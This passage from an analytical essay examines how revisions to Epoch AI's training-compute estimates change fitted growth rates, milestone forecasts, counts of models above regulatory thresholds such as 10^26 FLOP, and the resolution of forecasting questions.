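National accounts never become final either. Croushore follows the published figure for growth in US consumer spending in the second quarter of 1973. It was 0.8% in the first release that July, −1.3% in July 1982 and −0.2% in December 2003. But government statisticians usually revise their figures because fuller evidence has arrived, such as tax records or a census, whereas a later compute figure may rest on evidence no better than the first. The best substitute for a true value is a figure the developer has disclosed in detail, but most leading developers now disclose little.

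None of these methods can detect an error that both vintages share. If Epoch AI assumed the wrong utilization for a model in 2024 and still assumes it in 2026, r is zero even though the figure is wrong.

Statistical agencies also revise their figures on a timetable, so economists can compare every quarter's figure the same length of time after its first release. A compute figure may change after a week, after four years or never. If it hasn't changed, either somebody checked it and found it correct, or nobody looked again. A "last checked" date for each figure would distinguish the two cases.

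The samples are also small. Mankiw and Shapiro had only 29 quarters of data, but the government had revised every one of them several times. Epoch AI labeled 138 models as frontier in November 2026, and only a few of them have a public record of two different figures. For a group that small, listing each correction with its effect on the slope is more informative than reporting an average.

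## What do revisions mean for forecasts?

A correction's effect on a forecast depends on its size and on when the model was released. A threefold error in the compute estimate for the newest model can shift a milestone's forecast date by six months, while the same error for a model from the middle of the period has little effect.

### How one correction changes a projection

A correction of d orders of magnitude (OOM) to one model's figure changes the slope of the fitted line by d × (t − m) / S, where t is the model's release date, m the average date and S the sum of the squared distances from m. It also changes the height of the line. For a projection to a future date T, fitted to n models, the total change in OOM is

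d × [1/n + (T − m) × (t − m) / S]

In a dataset of eleven models released half a year apart, with compute growing exactly 5x per year, the dates run from −2.5 to 2.5 years measured from the middle model, so S, the sum of their squares, is 27.5. If the newest model's figure was three times too high, d, the change in its log10 compute after correction, is −0.477. The correction lowers the fitted slope by 0.477 × 2.5 / 27.5, or 0.043 OOM per year, and estimated growth drops from 5.0x to 4.5x per year.

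Four years after the newest model, T is 6.5 and the expression in brackets is 0.68. The projection for that date falls by 0.33 OOM, to a little under half its old value. Making up that difference takes six months at the new growth rate, so if the old line reached a threshold on that date, the new line reaches it six months later.

| Correction | Growth per year | Projection four years on, relative to the old one | Date of reaching a threshold |
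|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0x | 1.00 | – |
| Newest model cut by 3x | 4.5x | 0.47 | 6 months later |
| Middle model cut by 3x | 5.0x | 0.90 | Under a month later |
| Oldest model cut by 3x | 5.5x | 1.73 | 4 months earlier |
| Newest five models cut by 25% | 4.6x | 0.53 | 5 months later |
| All eleven models cut by 25% | 5.0x | 0.75 | 2 months later |

Some forecasters start from the newest model instead of the fitted line, and multiply its compute by the growth rate for each year ahead. A correction to that model's compute then changes both the starting point and the slope. Dividing its figure by three lowers the four-year projection by a factor of 4.5 and delays the projected crossing of the threshold by a year. Starting from the line is safer when the newest figure is a rough estimate, though the forecast then won't reflect any real break from the trend.

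### Random errors and errors that grow

Every figure in the table has some error. If the errors in log compute are independent of each other and average zero at every date, they make the slope less certain but don't bias it. When each error has a standard deviation of σ, the slope has a standard deviation of σ / √S. Applied to the eleven-model example, Epoch AI's confidence labels give these ranges:

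| Label on all eleven models | Range for a single figure | 90% range for a true growth rate of 5x |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x either way | 4.1x to 6.2x |
| Likely | 10x either way | 3.2x to 7.8x |
| Speculative | About 31x either way | 2.6x to 9.7x |

More data reduces this kind of error, especially if it covers a longer period. Extending the dataset from five years to ten, with models still half a year apart, requires 21 models in total and makes the range 2.6 times narrower on the log scale.

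Adding more models to a dataset doesn't correct an error that grows with time. If estimators overstate each year's models by g OOM more than the previous year's, the fitted slope is too high by exactly g OOM per year. For example, if the figures for the first models are right and the overstatement grows by 10% a year, a true growth rate of 4.5x a year looks like 5.0x. The error doesn't widen the confidence interval, because the points still lie just as close to a line.

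Estimates based on benchmark scores could contain this kind of error, because score gains from better algorithms can be counted as extra compute. Epoch AI cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.8x to 5.3x per year. If the rate is 3x, and the figures for the newest three of the eleven models were imputed from a curve that was accurate when the first of the three came out, the second figure would be 1.7 times too high and the third three times too high. Growth of 5.0x would then appear as 5.8x.

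### When one assumption affects many figures

An error in an assumption shared by several compute estimates affects the growth rate more than its size suggests. A 25% error is trivial for one model, but in the table of corrections, cutting the estimates for the newest five models by 25% lowers growth to 4.6x, nearly as much as cutting the newest model's alone by a factor of three. If the five errors were independent, some estimates would be too high and others too low, and the typical effect on the slope would be half as large.

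Epoch AI has to make such assumptions when developers leave out details. If Google doesn't name its chip, for example, Epoch AI may assume that the company used the current generation of its own TPUs. Epoch AI may also have to assume a number format. It lists the peak speed of an H100 chip as about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones. If estimators assumed 16-bit arithmetic for the newest three models in the example, but the developers had used 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization, the three estimates would be half the true figures, and the real growth rate would be 5.8x instead of 5.0x. In practice, utilization might be lower with 8-bit arithmetic, which would offset part of the error.

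Some figures also depend directly on the estimate for another model. For example, Inflection-2.5's figure depends on GPT-4's. Epoch AI also uses a comparison with GPT-4 to support its figures for Claude 3 Opus and the later Claude models. After a sharp revision to GPT-4's estimate, estimators would have to reconsider several models from the following two years, and the changes would probably all go in the same direction.

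### Why the largest models tend to be overestimated

Ranking models by estimated compute adds a bias even when the individual errors are random. Suppose two models used the same compute, but estimators put one 50% too high and the other 50% too low. The overestimated model is more likely to make the top ten, so a list of the largest models contains more overestimates than underestimates.

The size of the bias depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between models. Suppose the true figures from one period have a standard deviation of 0.6 OOM and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM, which is roughly what the "Confident" label implies. If both are normally distributed, the highest 10% of estimates are too high by an average of 0.24 OOM, or a factor of 1.7.

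If this bias stayed constant, it would raise the trend line without making it steeper. But developers used to disclose more, so older figures probably have smaller errors. With an error of 0.1 OOM, the same selection overstates compute by only 0.03 OOM. If the error rose from 0.1 to 0.3 OOM over five years, true growth of 5.0x per year would look like about 5.5x.

This is a simple model, and the real bias could be smaller. Errors would be less likely to change the ranking if the gaps between the leading runs were large. Some of the bias would also be removed if the estimator had already adjusted doubtful figures toward the trend. Missing figures can have the opposite effect. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP gives no figure for eight of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, so a ranking by compute leaves them out, however much compute they used.

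### Multiplying each figure by a random factor

In their 2022 bootstrap, Sevilla and colleagues multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor drawn from a log-uniform distribution between ½ and 2, so halving and doubling were equally likely. They chose this range because two estimation methods had differed by about a factor of 2 on a few papers.

That factor is too small for many of the figures now in Epoch AI's database. It corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.29 for a "Confident" estimate and 0.61 for a "Likely" one. Two methods can also agree because they use the same wrong input, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to the error.

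The method also has little effect on the result. The points already contain the estimators' real errors, and drawing random samples of them accounts for the resulting scatter, so the random factor only adds more noise. In Epoch AI's 2024 data, notable models lay about 1.8 OOM from the trend line (the root-mean-square error in a prediction test). Adding 0.17 OOM of independent noise would widen the interval for the slope by about 0.5%. For the top ten models, excluding the two AlphaGo systems, the scatter was 0.73 OOM, and the interval would widen by about 3%.

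So the random factor is harmless, and slightly cautious, where errors are independent. It doesn't account for shared errors, errors that grow with time, or selection bias. A better simulation would draw one factor for all models that share an assumption, such as 40% utilization, and another that increases gradually with release date. Each model would still have its own factor, with a range that reflects the evidence for its compute figure. DataHub's copy of Epoch AI's data has fields for the lower and upper bounds of each compute figure, and these could supply the ranges where they are filled in.

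### From GPT-3 to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

One way to test a growth rate is to check whether it would have predicted models that already exist. In May 2024, Epoch AI started from GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP, May 2020) and projected training compute to the release dates of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. It used growth rates of 4x and 5x per year, its preferred range at the time.

| Growth per year | Basis for the rate | March 2023 (FLOP) | December 2023 (FLOP) |
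|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x | Notable models, 2010 to June 2020 | 8 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| 4x | Low end of Epoch AI's 2024 range | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 5x | High end of Epoch AI's 2024 range | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 6.9x | Top ten models, 2010 to June 2020 | 7 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| 11.5x | OpenAI's 2018 trend | 2.7 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| – | Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

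The estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra fall between the 4x and 5x projections. Some agreement is expected, because Epoch AI had fitted those rates to data that included both models. Projections from the pre-June 2020 rates are a fairer test and also bracket both estimates, but their range for December 2023 covers a factor of 15.

Even those rates come from the 2024 version of the database, which wasn't available in 2020. A forecaster in May 2020 would probably have used OpenAI's trend, the best known at the time, and projected 13 times as much compute as GPT-4 is estimated to have used.

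The compute figures used to test forecasts are themselves estimates. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 is consistent with annual growth of 3.3x to 6.0x since GPT-3, so the test can rule out OpenAI's rate but can't distinguish 4x from 5x. The test also risks being circular, because Epoch AI's reviewers scrutinize figures far from the trend more closely.

The result also depends on starting from GPT-3. If the projection had started from AlphaGo Zero, using OpenAI's estimate of 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, the same rates would have put the largest model of March 2023 at 14 to 45 times GPT-4's compute.

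Later releases are a better test, because Epoch AI recommended 4–5x per year as a baseline for future growth before they came out. Projecting at that rate from Gemini 1.0 Ultra gives 2.6 to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP for February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. Epoch AI first estimated Grok 3 at 4.64 × 10^26, a third above the top of that range. It later lowered the estimate by 25% to 3.5 × 10^26, which brought it within the range. Epoch AI estimates Grok 4, released in July 2025, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, within the 4.5 to 6.5 × 10^26 projected for that month.

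The same projection gives 2.4 to 4.4 × 10^27 FLOP for September 2026. That is five to nine times the compute of Grok 4, which is still the largest run known to Epoch AI. Undisclosed runs could explain some of the gap. But Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer in 2025 not to expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027, which suggests that at least part of the gap reflects a real slowdown.

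### How many models will pass a threshold?

Regulators need to know how many models a compute threshold will cover and how large the biggest one will be. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the estimate is 81 models, with an interval of 45 to 148.

Epoch AI published a similar projection a month later, with an interactive tool. Its model first projects the compute of each year's largest training run from hardware investment, performance per dollar and training length. It then projects how many notable models developers will release, and assigns each a share of the largest run's compute by drawing from the historical distribution. Finally, it counts the models above each threshold. The main scenario assumes that the largest run's compute grows 4.6x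 per year.

| Models above 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative scenario | About 10 | 61 |
| Median scenario | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive scenario | About 80 | 528 |

Epoch AI's median forecast is higher than Kumar and Manning's. Epoch AI projects about 80 models by the start of 2028, and interpolating between that and its 2030 figure gives roughly 140 by the end of 2028, close to the top of Kumar and Manning's interval.

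These projections are sensitive to revisions because they count models above a fixed compute threshold. If all of Epoch AI's recent compute figures were twice the true values, the number of models would reach each projected level about five months late, since the compute used in the largest runs grows 4.6x per year and so doubles in about that time. The median projection for the start of 2027 would fall from 30 models to about 18.

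The mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP shows the same sensitivity in real data. Of the 25 models with a compute figure, six are at or below 1.2 × 10^25. If every figure were 25% too high, those six would drop off the list. Epoch AI also named 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't confidently rule out, so small errors could add models too.

### Which models belong in the count?

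The choice of which models to include can matter even more. When Epoch AI made its projection, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of them were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. A projection based on those 84 could miss three quarters of the models above the threshold. The gap should be smaller close to the frontier, since the largest models usually attract attention and qualify as notable soon after release.

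Late additions to the database affected the projection. In Epoch AI's data, the yearly number of notable models with a compute estimate had fallen slightly since 2021. An older copy of the database showed a similar fall that started earlier, which suggested that recent counts were low mainly because Epoch AI hadn't found all the models yet. For its aggressive scenario, Epoch AI assumed that this lag explained the whole decline, so it extended the 25% annual growth of 2010–2021 and got 310 models for 2030. For its conservative scenario, it extended a linear trend of three or four more models each year and got 68.

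The later rise in Stanford HAI's count for 2024 supports the idea of a lag. But Epoch AI's higher citation threshold could lower future counts even if developers' releases don't change. Scoring the 2025 projection fairly would require applying the 2025 criteria to the newer data.

Linking fine-tuned versions to their base models matters because Epoch AI counts distinct training runs. If each of the 30 models it expects by the start of 2027 had three fine-tuned versions, and inherited compute counted toward each, the total would be 120. The count under a law could fall between 30 and 120, depending on which modifications the law treats as new models.

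By the end of July 2025, only four models with a figure had a good case for being above 10^26 FLOP:

| Model | Evidence | Above 10^26 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Very likely |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Very likely, but perhaps not a separate run |
| Claude Opus 4 | Recorded as 1.5 × 10^26, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Uncertain |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 from benchmarks, but more from hardware | Depends on the method |

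The range for Claude Opus 4 is centred on 10^26 FLOP on a log scale, so the chance that it used more than that is about even if the ends of the range are equally uncertain. For GPT-4.5, the chance depends on the estimation method. It is about 29% if the errors in benchmark-based estimates are as large as in Epoch AI's own test. Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips and the length of training instead give a chance of about 94% and a central estimate of 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming that the two ranges are independent and that training used 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilization.

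There could therefore be one to four distinct runs, not counting models without a compute figure. There would be only one if Grok 4 continued Grok 3's run and the two uncertain models fell short. Epoch AI had projected ten by the start of 2026.

The latest published list of models above 10^25 FLOP is out of date, because in November 2026 Epoch AI's page still showed the 33 models it had identified by mid-2025. If Kumar and Manning count models in a similar way, the total would have to grow by about 38 models a year from mid-2025 to reach their median forecast for the end of 2028, and by 20 a year to reach the bottom of their interval. Between GPT-4's release and mid-2025, it grew by an average of about 14 a year. DataHub's description of its March 2026 copy lists two fields for models that are estimated to be, or may be, above 10^25 FLOP, so a newer count should be possible.

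### Thresholds in law

The EU's threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, the federal AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 used 10^26 to decide which models needed export controls, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total.

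A fixed threshold covers more models each year as compute grows. Kumar and Manning also consider thresholds that move with the largest training run. These would keep the number of covered models steadier, but a correction to one model's compute estimate could change the legal threshold for everyone. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest run, Epoch AI's revision of Grok 3 would have lowered it from 4.6 × 10^25 to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 3.4 × 10^25, would have gone from well below the threshold to just below it, although nothing about that model had changed. A regulator could avoid this by setting the threshold once a year and not applying later corrections retroactively.

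### Which version should settle a forecast?

Suppose someone had asked in 2024 whether a developer would release a model trained with more than 4 × 10^26 FLOP by the end of March 2025. The answer was yes according to Epoch AI's data from early 2025, because of Grok 3, but no according to its later data, so whether a forecast was judged correct would have depended on when someone checked.

Using the first published figure settles a question quickly, but that figure is often based on the least evidence, and models such as Claude 3 Opus had no figure for months. The latest figure uses the most evidence, but it is never final, and the rules for including models may have changed in the meantime. A good compromise is to use the data as they stand a fixed time after the deadline, such as twelve months, so that every forecast gets the same time for corrections and late additions. Participants who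 need an earlier answer could settle provisionally on the first figure.

Revisions also affect tests of forecasting methods on historical data. To check its projections, Epoch AI fitted its method to models released up to 2022 and predicted the number of new models above several compute thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by five models on average, and by 8.5 when Epoch AI used only models released up to 2019. Both tests used a recent version of the database, so the data on models released up to 2019 included corrections and additions from later years. This may have made the method look more accurate than it would have been in 2019. The 2024 counts were also incomplete, so the measured errors could change as Epoch AI adds more models from that year.

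*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares two well-known forecasts of when AI might match human abilities with later data. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much compute such an AI would need and when developers could afford it. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. The essay draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the inputs to Davidson's model with figures from Epoch AI.

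Those figures put growth in training compute at 3.6x per year and algorithmic progress at 3.0x per year, so "effective compute", which combines the two, grew about 10.7x per year. Cotra and Davidson had forecast spending and the price of compute fairly accurately. But they had not accounted for training runs getting longer, and they had badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which they put at about 1.3x per year.

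The 3.6x annual growth rate is the product of growth in spending, price-performance and training time. Epoch AI's direct estimate for leading language models since 2020 is 5x a year, which after five years would put compute about five times as high as 3.6x growth would. A reviewer who used 5x would judge the compute forecasts more harshly, without any new information about any model.

The conclusion about algorithmic progress doesn't depend on this choice. Over five years, progress of 3.0x per year compounds to 65 times as much as progress of 1.3x per year. Even the lowest estimate that Epoch AI cites, 1.8x per year, is well above what Cotra and Davidson assumed. A reviewer can be confident that they underestimated algorithmic progress, but should give a range for how far off they were on compute.

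### Writing a forecast that can be checked

Before fitting a trend, a forecaster should save the data file and record the download date, because Epoch AI replaces the file daily. Publishing the file with the forecast is even better, and Epoch AI's licence allows this with attribution. The documentation page, which defines the categories, is also worth saving.

A forecast also needs to specify in advance which models it covers. Epoch AI pointed out in September 2025 that the largest training runs were growing 5x per year, while most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years since GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute. Threefold growth over that period is about 1.6x per year. Either rate could describe "leading models", so a forecaster who defines the term after seeing the results could claim success with almost any prediction.

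A precise question might read: "Will at least 20 separate pretraining runs above 10^26 FLOP have produced a publicly released model by December 31, 2027?" The fine print would name Epoch AI's database as the source, use the copy from December 31, 2028, and fix the criteria as they stood when the question opened. It would exclude fine-tunes of a model already counted, and specify how to treat a model that has no compute figure or that Epoch AI labels only as possibly above the threshold. The question gives an exact date because "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year.

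The forecaster can then refit the trend under plausible corrections. A sensible set would include dividing the newest figure by three, multiplying it by three, changing the assumed utilization for all recent models at once, and removing every figure imputed from benchmarks. Refitting with each possible treatment of linked models, such as Grok 3 and Grok 4, would show how much the links affect the trend. The same test is worth running for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master if the trend begins before 2018.

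Forecasters should report these results next to the headline number. In the eleven-model example, a forecaster could report growth of 5.0x per year and add that dividing the newest compute estimate by three would lower growth to 4.5x and delay the milestone by six months. If xAI or OpenAI later disclosed a chip count, readers could work out roughly how much to adjust the forecast without waiting for a new analysis.
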